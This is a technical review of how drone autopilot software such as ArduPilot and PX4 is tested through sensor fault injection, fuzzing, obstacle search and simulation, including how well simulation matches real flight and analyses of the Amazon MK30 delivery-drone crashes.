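The effect of a fault depends on when it starts, so injecting each fault once tests very little. Testing every case takes far too long. Suppose a two-minute mission has five types of sensor and ten types of fault, with three sizes, four durations and a possible start in every second. At eight times real time, the tester needs:

- 5 × 10 × 3 × 4 × 120 = 72,000 flights with one fault, which take 12.5 days;
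- 72,000 × 71,999 / 2 ≈ 2.6 billion flights with two faults, which take about 1,200 years.

Random sampling is the simplest way to reduce the number of cases. It treats all cases alike, so it also shows how often faults cause a failure, but it rarely injects faults during short phases of the flight. Suppose a bug appears only if a particular one of five sensors fails during the last 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. On average, one random run in a hundred will trigger it, and the tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Other searches find such bugs faster by using knowledge of the software or the results of earlier runs.

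### What real sensor bugs need

*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), by Taylor, Boubin and colleagues, shows which faults are worth injecting. The researchers started with more than 22,000 issue reports on ArduPilot and PX4, kept bugs that developers had fixed between 2016 and 2020, removed duplicates and build-system problems, and classified the remaining 277.

| Cause | Bugs | Crashes | Fly-aways | Share with either |
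|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 183 | 18 | 6 | 13% |
| Mishandled sensor readings | 63 | 17 | 6 | 37% |
| Memory errors | 13 | 11 | 0 | 85% |
| Other | 18 | 1 | 0 | 6% |

Mishandled sensor readings are the second most common cause of crashes according to the study's table, one crash behind the first, although they are described in the abstract as the leading cause. A sensor-handling bug is still much more likely to cause a crash than an ordinary logic error. Memory errors are even more likely to cause one, but they are rare.

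Of the 63 sensor bugs, 25 appear when a sensor fails completely. Sixteen of these appear no matter when the sensor fails, so even a random search should find them. Four appear only if the failure happens in a particular flight mode, and five only if several failures happen in a particular order. In one of those five, PX4 loses satellite positioning and starts a failsafe. Then the battery runs low, and a second failsafe tries to fly the drone home. The drone can't do that without knowing its position, so PX4 switches to circling on the spot. This cancels the first failsafe, and the drone stays in the air until the battery is empty.

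No search in an ordinary simulator will find all 63 bugs. Seventeen are in sensor drivers, so they appear only on particular hardware, and five appear only when a broken sensor floods the processor with interrupts.

### Avis: failing sensors when the flight mode changes

Part of the same group built *Avis* to find bugs that depend on timing. It relies on the observation that an autopilot usually handles a failure with different code in each flight mode, such as take-off, waypoint flight and landing. Two satellite failures a second apart in the same mode will probably run the same code, so Avis starts with the moments when the mode changes:

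1. It flies the mission without faults and puts the time of each mode change in a queue.
2. It takes the first time from the queue and flies the mission once for each combination of sensors that could fail at that moment.
3. If a flight breaks a safety rule, it reports a bug. If not, it adds that flight's mode changes to the queue, together with the failures already injected, so that later flights can add more.
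4. It moves the time from step 2 forward by one time step, puts it at the end of the queue and continues with the next.

Suppose a mission has five time steps, the mode changes at steps 1, 2 and 4, and the drone has a satellite receiver and a barometer. Avis starts at step 1, where it fails the receiver, then the barometer, then both together. It does the same at step 2 and then at step 4, leaving step 3 for later.

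Avis saves further flights with two shortcuts. It treats backup sensors of the same type as interchangeable, so a drone with one primary compass and two backups needs five tests of compass failures instead of seven. It also stops adding failures to a combination that has already caused a problem at the same point in the flight. A second bug can therefore stay hidden until developers fix the first, so they have to run the search again after each fix.

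The pass criterion has two parts. The autopilot program must keep running and the drone must not hit anything. The flight must also resemble the fault-free ones. Avis describes the drone at each moment by its position, acceleration and flight mode, and combines the differences between two flights into one distance:

*d = √(d(position)² + d(acceleration)² + d(mode)²)*

The mode difference is the number of mode changes between the two modes, and Avis scales the other two to a similar range. The limit is the largest distance between any two fault-free flights at the same moment, so one unusual fault-free flight raises it for every later test. A flight fails if it is further than this limit from every fault-free flight, unless the drone has entered a mode that the developers have declared safe, such as returning home. The drone must then make progress towards home.

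Taylor, Chen and colleagues tested Avis on two short missions with ArduPilot 3.6.9 and PX4 1.9.0. They compared it with random injection and with Bayesian fault injection, which uses a model trained on earlier runs to predict dangerous faults. Each method had two hours per mission. The researchers also put five known bugs back into the code.

| Search | Unsafe flights found | Previously unknown bugs | Known bugs found, of 5 |
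|---|---|---|---|
| Avis | 165 | 10 | 5 |
| Bayesian, in Avis's search order | 70 | 4 of the same 10 | 2 |
| Bayesian, original version | 2 | not given | 0 |
| Random | 5 | not given | 0 |

The paper's headline figure, that Avis is 2.4 times faster than the previous best method, comes from comparing Avis with the version of that method in the second row, which already uses Avis's search order. The original version of that method did badly partly because its model needed about ten seconds to assess each possible injection. It could assess 720 in two hours, while the simulated drone read its sensors at least 1,000 times a second.

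One of the new ArduPilot bugs appears when the IMU fails less than 2 metres above the ground during a landing. ArduPilot breaks off the landing and tries to fly home using satellite positioning, which is too imprecise for changing height so close to the ground, and the drone crashes. Continuing the landing would have been safer. Avis found this bug within an hour, and the researchers estimate that random injection would need nearly ten hours to have a 98% chance of finding it.

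All the injected failures were "clean", meaning that the sensor stopped for good and its driver reported the failure. These should be easier for an autopilot to handle than a barometer that drifts without reporting an error, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the software handles faults it has to detect for itself.

### IMU faults that give wrong values

Khan, Ivaki and Madeira (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience*, injected seven kinds of wrong value into PX4's simulated IMU during ten missions over Valencia, flown at 5 to 25 km/h. Each fault affected the accelerometers, the gyroscopes or both, started 90 seconds after take-off and lasted 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds. This gave 840 flights with faults, plus ten without. A mission counted as completed only if the drone neither crashed nor triggered a failsafe.

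All ten fault-free missions succeeded, but only about 120 of the 840 missions with injected faults did. Each percentage below comes from 40 flights, so one flight is 2.5%.

| Injected value | Accelerometers | Gyroscopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 67.5% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Added noise | 60% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Frozen at the last value | 42.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Random values | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| One random constant | 2.5% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
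| Maximum | 2.5% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Minimum | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Gyroscope faults were usually worse than accelerometer faults. A gyroscope reading of zero did less harm than most, probably because it is nearly correct while the drone flies straight. The 17.5% success rate when both sensors gave maximum values is hard to explain, since only one flight in 40 succeeded when either sensor alone had the same fault.

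Even a 2-second fault ended 80% of the missions. These low completion rates are for a severe case, because Khan and colleagues assumed that each fault affected all the redundant IMUs at once. A software error or a loud sound at the sensors' resonant frequency might do that, but if only one IMU broke, PX4 could switch to another.

The pass criterion also groups controlled landings with crashes as failures. Among the failed missions with a 2-second fault, 73% crashed and 27% ended in a failsafe. With a 30-second fault, 34% crashed. These percentages imply about 123 crashes from the short fault and 64 from the long one. This may be partly because PX4 needed at least 1.9 seconds to trigger a failsafe, so a short fault often ended before PX4 could react. The classification may also matter, since a drone can trigger a failsafe and still hit the ground hard. The paper's text gives the share of failsafes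 among all failed missions as 62.5%, but its tables imply about 38%, so 62.5% is probably the share of crashes.

### Errors in the computer

A drone can also fail because of a computer error, even when every sensor works. Radiation or a disturbance in the supply voltage can flip a single bit, and the effect depends on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a coordinate as a 64-bit number with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. For a waypoint at 10 metres, flipping the last bit of the fraction moves it by less than the width of an atom. Flipping the sign moves it to −10 metres, and flipping the third-lowest bit of the exponent moves it to 160 metres.

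Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (*MAVFI*, 2021) injected such errors into the programs on a simulated drone's companion computer. These programs turn camera data into a three-dimensional map, check for collisions, plan a path and calculate flight commands. The researchers flipped one bit in one program, once per flight. They ran 300 such flights in each of four environments and compared them with 100 error-free flights. They also tested a small neural network that monitors the values passed between the programs and triggers a recalculation of the flight commands when a value changes abnormally.

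| Environment | No error | One flipped bit | Flipped bit, with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Few obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 95% |
| Many obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 84.7% |

Errors in the map had little effect. If a bit flip makes one small cube of an obstacle look empty, the cubes around it are still marked as occupied, so the planner avoids the obstacle. Errors in planning and control affect the drone's motion almost directly and lowered the success rate by up to 8 percentage points. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that planning and control need more protection than perception. The general pattern is plausible, but they flew only 100 flights per program, and a difference of 8 points between two sets of that size is about two standard errors. The ranking of the individual programs is therefore uncertain.

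With many obstacles, 15% of flights failed without any injected error, and about 25% failed with a bit flip, a difference of about 10 percentage points. Counting all of the latter failures as effects of the bit flip would more than double its apparent harm.

A more recent study, *Glitch in the Sky* (2026), targets PX4's failsafe code. It combines simulated computing faults with physical ones on an STM32 microcontroller, a type of chip common in flight controllers. The physical tests can reveal effects that the simulated fault model leaves out.

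### Fuzzing guided by written rules

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. An ordinary fuzzer looks for inputs that crash the program, so it would miss a drone that opens its parachute while climbing, because the software keeps running normally. *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines 56 rules of correct behaviour, mostly taken from the documentation of the autopilots ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. According to ArduPilot's documentation, for example, the parachute may open only if the motors are armed and the drone is above a minimum altitude, not climbing, and not in an acrobatic mode.

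PGFuzz turns each rule into a number that is positive while the drone obeys the rule and negative once it breaks it. For the parachute, the number is:

*D = −min(P₁, max(P₂, P₃, P₄, P₅))*

*P₁* is 1 if the parachute is open and −1 if it is closed. Each of the other four terms represents one of the four conditions and is positive if the drone violates it. The term for climbing is the gain in altitude since the last step divided by the current altitude.

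Suppose the minimum altitude is 100 metres, and the drone has climbed from 104 to 106 metres with its parachute open. Then *P₁* is 1, the climbing term is 2/106 ≈ 0.02, and the other three are negative. *D* is −0.02, so the drone has broken the rule. While the parachute is closed, *D* stays at 1 whatever the drone does, so it can't guide the search. PGFuzz therefore also tracks the separate terms. If increasing the throttle raises the climbing term, PGFuzz records this and increases the throttle again the next time it picks that input.

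PGFuzz's inputs are commands, configuration parameters and conditions such as wind. It first identifies which inputs can affect a given rule and ignores the rest. After a violation, it repeats the flight, removing the inputs one at a time to find which were necessary. In one case, a sequence of acrobatic mode, wind and the command to open the parachute still violates the rule when the wind is removed.

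PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown bugs in 48 hours. Random fuzzing found 36, or 63 when restricted to relevant inputs, so both selecting the inputs and guiding the search helped. All the bugs from random fuzzing were program crashes caused by arithmetic errors.

Of the 156 bugs, 90 are program crashes of that same kind, and 120 can be triggered by changing a parameter alone. Developers had acknowledged 106 bugs and patched nine when the paper appeared. ArduPilot's developers planned no fix for 71 of the acknowledged bugs, because they hold users responsible for entering sensible parameter values and because checking every value would take up scarce memory on the flight controller. A team that tests one fixed configuration can ignore most of these bugs unless operators change parameters in the field.

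Kim and colleagues classify 31 of the 156 bugs as errors in the flight logic. The parachute rule exposed one of them, because ArduPilot checked only the altitude when a user released the parachute by hand. They also found an important check missing in PX4. Version 1.7.4 limited the delay before the satellite failsafe to valid values, but developers had removed this check by version 1.9. If a user entered a negative delay and the drone lost its satellite signal while circling a point, the failsafe did not trigger, and in simulation the drone drifted up to 70 metres off its path. Wind or another environmental condition contributed to only six of the bugs.

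A rule-based search can also report failures that can happen only in simulation. PGFuzz once changed a parameter that switches off the simulated engine and reported the resulting fall as a violation. The researchers removed such inputs by hand.

### Searching over wind and obstacles

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. This suits disturbances such as wind, because almost any drone will crash if the gusts are strong enough. At each time step, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable choice. If gusts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the penalty for a gust of strength *g* is *g² / 2σ²*.

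With *σ* = 2 m/s, the penalty is 8 points for one gust of 8 m/s, but only 2 points for four successive gusts of 2 m/s from the same side, at 0.5 points each. If both sequences push the drone into a wall, the search chooses the four moderate gusts, which are e⁶ ≈ 400 times more likely under this model. Real gusts last, so successive ones are not independent, and a wind model that ignores this will rank the failures wrongly.

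Surrealist places obstacles by evolutionary search, keeping the changes that bring the drone closer to a failure. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) extends this search to also favour layouts in which repeated flights take different paths, which can be a sign that the planner is close to choosing another route.

Since 2024, researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition at SBFT, a workshop on automatic software testing, and since 2025 also at ICST, a larger testing conference. In ICST's *UAV Testing Competition*, entrants submit programs that place box-shaped obstacles to make PX4's camera-based avoidance software crash the drone or take it far off its route. Entrants can change only the obstacles, not the mission or the aircraft, so the competition does not test how the software handles wind.

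A flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, 2 points within 1 metre and 1 point within 1.5 metres. Because the same test can turn out differently each time, the organisers fly it three times and average the points. The score is:

*score = 10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)*

A two-obstacle test that earns 5 points in a four-minute flight scores 3.1. A three-obstacle test with the same points and flight time would score 1.4, so simple layouts have a large advantage.

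| Year | Simulations allowed per mission | How the ranking treats similar tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200 | Lower score if flight paths are alike |
| 2025 | 100 | 75% for failures, 25% for varied obstacles |
| 2026 | 100 | 50% for failures, 25% for varied obstacles, 25% for varied flight paths |

In *ICST 2025 UAV testing competition*, Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025) published every entrant's tests and scores, so other researchers can check the results and compare new tools with them. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) recalculated the scores for three missions that appeared in all three years. The best entrant of 2025 used little more than random sampling. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), by two of the same researchers, describes how it draws obstacles from a chosen range and tries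 them in a crude simulator that is about ten times faster than the full one. *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) presents a more elaborate entry that learns by trial and error where to put obstacles. Of its 17 tests for the three missions, only two brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The 100 simulations per mission may be too few for a learning method.

Shrinah and colleagues then replaced the crude simulator with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. They trained it on 2,716 simulated flights along one straight route. For any other mission, they rotate and shift the obstacles to fit that route. Under the 2026 rules, 58 of their 60 scored tests brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with 43 of 56 for the most precise entrant. They came second overall. Their obstacle layouts were the most varied, but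 the resulting flight paths were among the least varied, so many of the tests probably put the drone in similar situations.

They also report that 42% of their simulations produced a close approach, against 10% for random tests under the same constraints. The 42% excludes the flights used to train the network, and including them lowers the figure to 18% (640 out of 3,616). The network is worth training only if a team reuses it on many missions, and its predictions get worse on routes unlike the one it was trained on. The typical error was 0.7 metres where the mission crossed the obstacle area once and 1.5 metres where it crossed three times.

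The measure of success also has weaknesses. Passing an obstacle at 1.4 metres is not a crash, and some drones have to fly closer than that to do their job. Averaging can also hide a crash. Shrinah and colleagues confirm a test by averaging the drone's smallest distance to the obstacle in each of three flights. If the drone hits the obstacle in one flight and passes it at 2.5 and 2.6 metres in the others, the average is 1.7 metres and the test does not count, even though the worst flight matters more in a safety test.

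### Tests written by language models

Setting up a simulated test takes a lot of manual work, and much of the research of 2025 and 2026 uses language models to reduce it. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) divides the work among several AI agents. One describes a scenario, such as a search in fog over hilly ground, and others prepare the simulator, write the mission and analyse the results. SaFliTe, a tool that Shrinah and colleagues mention, adds a language model to an existing search. The model uses a safety goal written in ordinary language and the drone's current state to predict which tests are worth running.

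A generated test may not run, or may run without testing what it should. Yuan and Kurdahi measured this for self-driving cars. They gave a language model a driving scenario and a description of a fault, and asked for a program that combined the two. At the first attempt, 68% of the programs compiled, and 81% of those ran properly, so about 55% were usable. After further training on 600 corrected examples, about 89% of the model's programs for 200 new combinations were usable.

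They also compared the generated tests with ones engineers wrote by hand. When the car lost 10% of its camera images, it overtook successfully in 55% of the hand-written tests and 62% of the generated ones. The generated tests were somewhat too easy in this case, although both sets showed the same trend as more images went missing. The figures may not apply to drones, but drone tests can fail in the same ways.

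The strongest result for drones so far is the 105 flaws that Liang and colleagues' AI agents found in PX4 and ArduPilot. Those agents start from the source code, so they can target a particular line instead of waiting for a flight to go wrong. None of the searches over sensor failures or obstacles can do this.

### From a reported failure to a confirmed bug

A search can report the same bug many times. If the ten new bugs Avis found account for all 165 of its unsafe flights, each bug caused about 16 of them on average. A tool that finds more failures may have found fewer bugs, so comparisons between tools should count bugs rather than failures. Grouping failures by flight path helps, but different bugs can lead to similar crashes, and the same bug can cause a crash in one flight and a harmless detour in another. The only sure way to tell which failures share a cause is to fix the suspected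 bug and rerun all the failed tests.

Each failure has to be repeatable. Avis saves the injected faults and repeats them at the same interval after a mode change. If it used clock times, a flight running half a second late would receive the fault in the wrong phase.

Developers had confirmed two of Avis's ten new bugs by the time of publication and 106 of PGFuzz's 156. A low rate may only mean that developers had not yet checked the rest. A confirmed bug is a real defect in the code, but the simulated drone may have crashed partly because of a flaw in the simulation, such as a plant model that makes recovery from a tumble too slow.

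Evidence from real flights is almost entirely missing. The experiments with Avis and MAVFI, the IMU study and the drone competitions all took place in simulation, as did the flights that Kim and colleagues describe in detail. Khan and colleagues call for real-world experiments to validate their findings. A team could reproduce some of these failures cheaply. ArduPilot's landing bug, for instance, requires an IMU failure less than 2 metres above the ground, which a team could trigger on a small drone over a net.

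## Whether simulated results hold in real flight

A simulated test predicts a real flight only if the simulated drone behaves like the real one in the ways that matter for the test. The differences between simulation and real flight, called the simulation-to-reality gap, come from wrong parameter values in the plant model, physical effects its equations leave out, and situations nobody thought to simulate.

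### Where the gap comes from

Wrong numbers are the easiest to fix, because an engineer can weigh the drone and measure its thrust on a test stand. If uncorrected, they can use up a control loop's safety margin. In the earlier example, a control loop with a 40-millisecond delay had 11° of phase margin at a crossover frequency of 15 rad/s. If the real rotors respond 20% more strongly than the simulated ones, the crossover frequency rises to about 18 rad/s, where the same delay removes 41° of phase margin and leaves only 4°. Some numbers also change with use, because a battery's voltage falls during each flight and a worn propeller produces less thrust.

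Missing physics is harder to deal with, because no choice of parameters can fully replace an absent term. Near the ground, for example, a rotor produces more thrust at the same speed. Cheeseman and Bennett's formula of 1955 estimates this ground effect for a single helicopter rotor of radius *R* at height *z*:

*thrust near the ground / thrust in free air = 1 / (1 − (R / 4z)²)*

Ground effect increases the thrust of a rotor with a 12 cm radius by 6.7% at a height of 12 cm, but by only 0.4% at half a metre. If an engineer measures thrust in a hover at 12 cm and uses a model without ground effect, the thrust constant will be 6.7% too high and will give the right thrust only at that height. At 10 metres, the command that holds the real drone at a constant height will make the simulated one accelerate upward at 0.65 m/s².

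Simple models also leave out the airflow between rotors. In fast forward flight, the rear rotors work in air that the front ones have disturbed, and a drone that descends straight down can sink into its own downwash and lose thrust. Frames also bend, so the IMU measures the frame's vibration along with the drone's motion. A chipped propeller reduces thrust, which a model can represent by changing a number, but it also causes vibration that many models cannot represent.

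Mandrioli and colleagues used a model of the Crazyflie drone's physics that assumed a rigid, symmetric frame and motors that respond instantly, and left out ground effect. The real drone swayed unpredictably during the first two seconds of flight, but the simulated one did not. They attribute this swaying to ground effect. The drone also sways because its camera cannot register movements smaller than a pixel, so it drifts a little before the controller reacts. The software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop setups reproduced this second kind of swaying because they included the camera's limit, while a simpler simulation of the controller and aircraft left the limit out and did not.

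Even a perfect plant model cannot show how the drone's software responds to situations that no test includes, such as encountering a crane.

### Comparing simulated and real flights

To check a simulator, engineers can fly the real drone, log its motor commands and path, and give the simulated drone the same commands. The two paths soon separate even if the model is good. If the simulated rotors produce 1% too much thrust, a drone that should hover is 5 cm too high after one second and 4.9 metres too high after ten. Engineers can learn more by cutting the log into windows of about a second, starting the simulated drone from the recorded state at the beginning of each window, and comparing the simulated and recorded states at the end.

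The other method is to give both drones the same mission and let the autopilot fly them. This is closer to how the team will use the simulator, but the autopilot's corrections hide errors in the model. If the simulated rotors are 10% too weak, the autopilot spins them about 5% faster and the path looks right. Comparing the motor commands as well as the paths exposes the error.

Engineers also need to test the model on manoeuvres they did not use to fit it. Suppose the real drag is 0.05 N times the square of the speed in m/s, which gives 1.25 N at 5 m/s. A model that sets drag at 0.25 N times the speed gives the same value at 5 m/s, but at 15 m/s it predicts 3.75 N when the real drag is 11.25 N. More flights at 5 m/s would not reveal the mistake. In *NeuroBEM* (2021), Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and colleagues combined a physical rotor model with a neural network that corrects its errors, and tested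 the combined model on flights outside the training set. The combined model's prediction errors were about half those of earlier models.

Real flights also differ from one another, so a simulated path does not have to match any single one. In Mandrioli and colleagues' successful flights, the drone's position at a given moment varied by up to 10 cm from one flight to another. A simulated path within that range is about as close to a real flight as another real flight would be.

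In tests, the simulation setups were broadly consistent with real flight when the drone ran its unmodified software, but the results often diverged once the software had bugs. A simulator that reproduces normal flights well may therefore still mispredict how faulty code behaves, so a team using it to find bugs also has to compare simulated and real results for some abnormal flights.

### Does simulation rank versions correctly?

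A team choosing between two versions of its software only needs the simulator to rank them correctly. If version A lands 20 cm from the target in simulation and 55 cm in flight, and version B lands 25 cm away in simulation and 60 cm in flight, the simulator greatly underestimates both errors but still ranks the better version first. Schroder and colleagues' landing system was also less accurate in flight than in simulation, but that does not show whether the simulator ranked their three simulated versions correctly. Checking the ranking would require flying all three.

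Mandrioli and colleagues' scores allow a small check of whether simulation ranks software versions in the same order as flight. Of their 11 versions, including the unmodified one, six failed in flight and five passed, giving 30 pairs of one bad and one good version. SIL and HIL each gave the bad version a clearly worse score in 15 pairs. In their remaining 15 pairs, SIL reversed the order in 13, while HIL reversed it in only three and mostly showed no clear difference. The researchers chose bugs that would bring out the differences between setups, so agreement should be better for ordinary code changes.

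*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure how much a simulator's ranking errors matter, using robot arms. For each control program, it takes the largest difference in real performance between that program and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The score is the average of these differences over all programs. For example, if three programs succeed in 90%, 85% and 40% of real trials and the simulator swaps the first two, the score is (5 + 5 + 0) / 3 ≈ 3 percentage points. If it swaps the last two instead, the score is 30. Drone teams could use the same measure, but they would have to fly the versions that did badly in simulation as well as the one that did best.

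*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), the study of neural-network controllers for racing drones, compared controllers trained on one fixed set of drone parameters with controllers trained on parameters that varied at random by up to 30%. Controllers trained without variation failed on the real drones. More variation made the controllers more robust but slower. A simulator with the same fixed parameters would probably rank the controllers trained without variation above the others, the reverse of their ranking in real flight. Testing every version over a range of plausible parameters is a simple protection against this.

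*What Matters in Learning a Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring the important parameters carefully and varying others only where needed. The same applies to testing, because a range of parameters that includes physically impossible drones produces false alarms.

### Swift and what followed

The best-known drone trained with corrections from flight data is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. In 2023, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues reported in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They trained its neural network in simulation and flew the drone on the real track. They then calculated how the recorded flights differed from the simulator's predictions, added corrections to the simulator, and trained the network further.

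One correction adjusted the drone's simulated motion by finding the recorded moments most similar to each simulated one and averaging the model's errors there. If the model predicted an acceleration of 20 m/s² and had been too high by 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2 m/s² at similar moments, the corrected value would be 18.8 m/s². A second correction imitated the errors in Swift's estimate of its own position. Both relied on recordings from similar flights, so they are weak evidence of how the drone would perform on a different track, with a damaged propeller or in new lighting.

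Later work has tried to reduce this dependence. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi using a single camera, an IMU and onboard computing. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that updates both the model and the controller during flight, adapting to wind or a new payload within seconds. This reduces the gap between simulation and flight, but the updated controller is no longer the one that passed the simulated tests, so testers have to test the updating process as well.

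### Four crashes without a clear cause

In 30 flights with the unmodified Crazyflie software, Mandrioli and colleagues had four immediate crashes. They mention one possible explanation from the manufacturer, that the tiny moving parts inside the IMU can get stuck.

Four of the 30 real flights crashed, a rate of 13% (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 31%). The simulated setups could not have produced this crash rate because they are deterministic, so 30 runs would have repeated the same successful flight. The comparison with simulation uses only the 26 successful real flights, so it shows that the simulator predicts the path well if the drone does not crash.

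The crashes also make the bug experiments harder to interpret. If the unmodified software crashes 13% of the time, one crash with altered software is not strong evidence that the bug caused it. Mandrioli and colleagues therefore repeated the flights that crashed immediately, to rule out a stuck IMU. At that rate, two crashes in a row would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

If the manufacturer's explanation is right, a tester could freeze the simulated IMU before take-off and check whether the software still starts the motors. This would show how the software responds to a stuck IMU, but only tests with real sensors can show how often IMUs get stuck.

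### Two delivery drones that lost power in the air

Two sets of accidents involving Amazon's MK30 delivery drone show the gap between simulation and real flight outside the laboratory. The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, flies on wings and drops packages from about 4 metres, according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

On December 16, 2024, two MK30 drones crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was starting to land after a practice delivery when it shut off its motors 66 metres above the ground, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Four minutes later, the second drone shut off its motors at 56 metres.

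The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces this finding from accident record WPR25LA063. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the drone's lidar more prone to false readings in rain, and that such readings made the software treat the drone as already landed.

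Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg describes light rain, while FLYING Magazine reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's copy lists the weather as visual conditions, which doesn't rule out light rain because visibility can still be good. Both accounts agree on the software update and the false altitude, so the case for testing false altitudes does not depend on the weather.

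The design of the landing check may also have mattered. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say that the previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two switches that were pressed in when it touched the ground. Its software required two of the three to indicate a landing, so a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough. The MK30 has no such switches. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found ways to replicate what the switches did. It also said that it now combines several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

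A fairly simple SIL test could have exposed the problem, although this is an inference. In the test, the simulated drone approaches the pad, and at a true height of 60 metres the lidar starts to report falsely that the ground is immediately below, while the satellite receiver and barometer remain correct. The run fails if the motors stop while the true height is above, say, 20 cm. This would show whether a false lidar reading alone is enough to shut off the motors.

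Discovering that the update had made false readings more likely requires a different test, which runs the old and new software on the same raw lidar data, including recordings from rain and dust, and compares the heights they calculate. Both versions would pass in a simulator that supplies perfect distances, or on a test rig that inserts finished height readings after the altered code.

Amazon's own account of the MK30's development describes more than 6,300 test flights totalling 1,070 hours. Engineers also sprayed the drone with water and submerged its spinning motors. The account mentions flights to validate Amazon's aerodynamic and flight control models, but no SIL or HIL tests. The test flights led up to regulatory approval in October 2024, so they probably provide little evidence about the update that Amazon was testing in December.

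Some of Amazon's fault tests use real obstacles. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 flight test of the MK30's emergency landing after a delivery. The team put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30. Amazon has not said publicly whether it simulated the December update before flying it, what errors its simulated lidar could produce, or what counted as a pass.

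Amazon paused its drone flights in January 2025 but said the December crashes were not the main reason. It had found that dust in Arizona could also cause false altitude readings in rare cases. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude sensing in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

### Two drones and one crane

On October 1, 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies NTSB records, gives the sequence of events:

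| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and sees no obstruction |
| 7:30–8:00 | Workers raise the crane, about 2 km from the drones' base |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves the base |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The next scan was due around midday. The crane's tip was about 60.1 metres above the ground, and the planned route was at about 61 metres. Even if every height was exact, the drones had less than a metre of clearance, and an ordinary barometer error could be larger than that. The crane operator estimated that the drones hit much lower, at 46 to 50 metres. But NTSB Reports gives the first drone's last recorded height as about 61 metres, when it was some 46 metres short of the crane.

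The second drone descended from 61 to about 18 metres in its last four seconds of data. FLYING Magazine says it is unclear whether this happened before the collision. The drone was flying east, and its data ended about 49 metres east of the crane, so at least part of the descent probably came after the collision.

DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) suggests either a failure of obstacle detection or a gap in planning. Amazon says the MK30 detects obstacles such as clotheslines during the delivery descent and looks for other aircraft during the rest of the flight, but does not say that it also looks for fixed structures at cruising height. If the drone doesn't look for them, the perception software may have worked as designed.

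A simulated test could have distinguished between these explanations, though this too is an inference. The tester would place a crane that is missing from the map across the route, both at the planned height and a little below it, and check whether the drone avoids it. Modelling the crane as a solid box instead of an open framework would make the test much too easy. At about 30 m/s, a drone that needs two seconds to detect and avoid an obstacle must see it from 60 metres away. At that distance, a strut 20 cm thick covers little more than one pixel in a camera with 640 pixels across a 90° view.

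The second collision also suggests a test of the dispatch system. The first drone's data stopped more than seven minutes before the second left the base. A tester could simulate two drones, cut off all data from the first, and check whether the system holds back the second on the same route. Amazon has not published its rules for this situation or said whether it had simulated it.

Amazon completed an internal review and planned to resume deliveries two days after the collisions (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). It added more visual inspections to look for cranes, according to DroneXL. These inspections shorten the time a new crane can go unnoticed, but do not change what the drone itself can detect. The NTSB classed the case as an investigation into underlying safety issues, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary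 findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. NTSB Reports lists a factual report but no probable cause.

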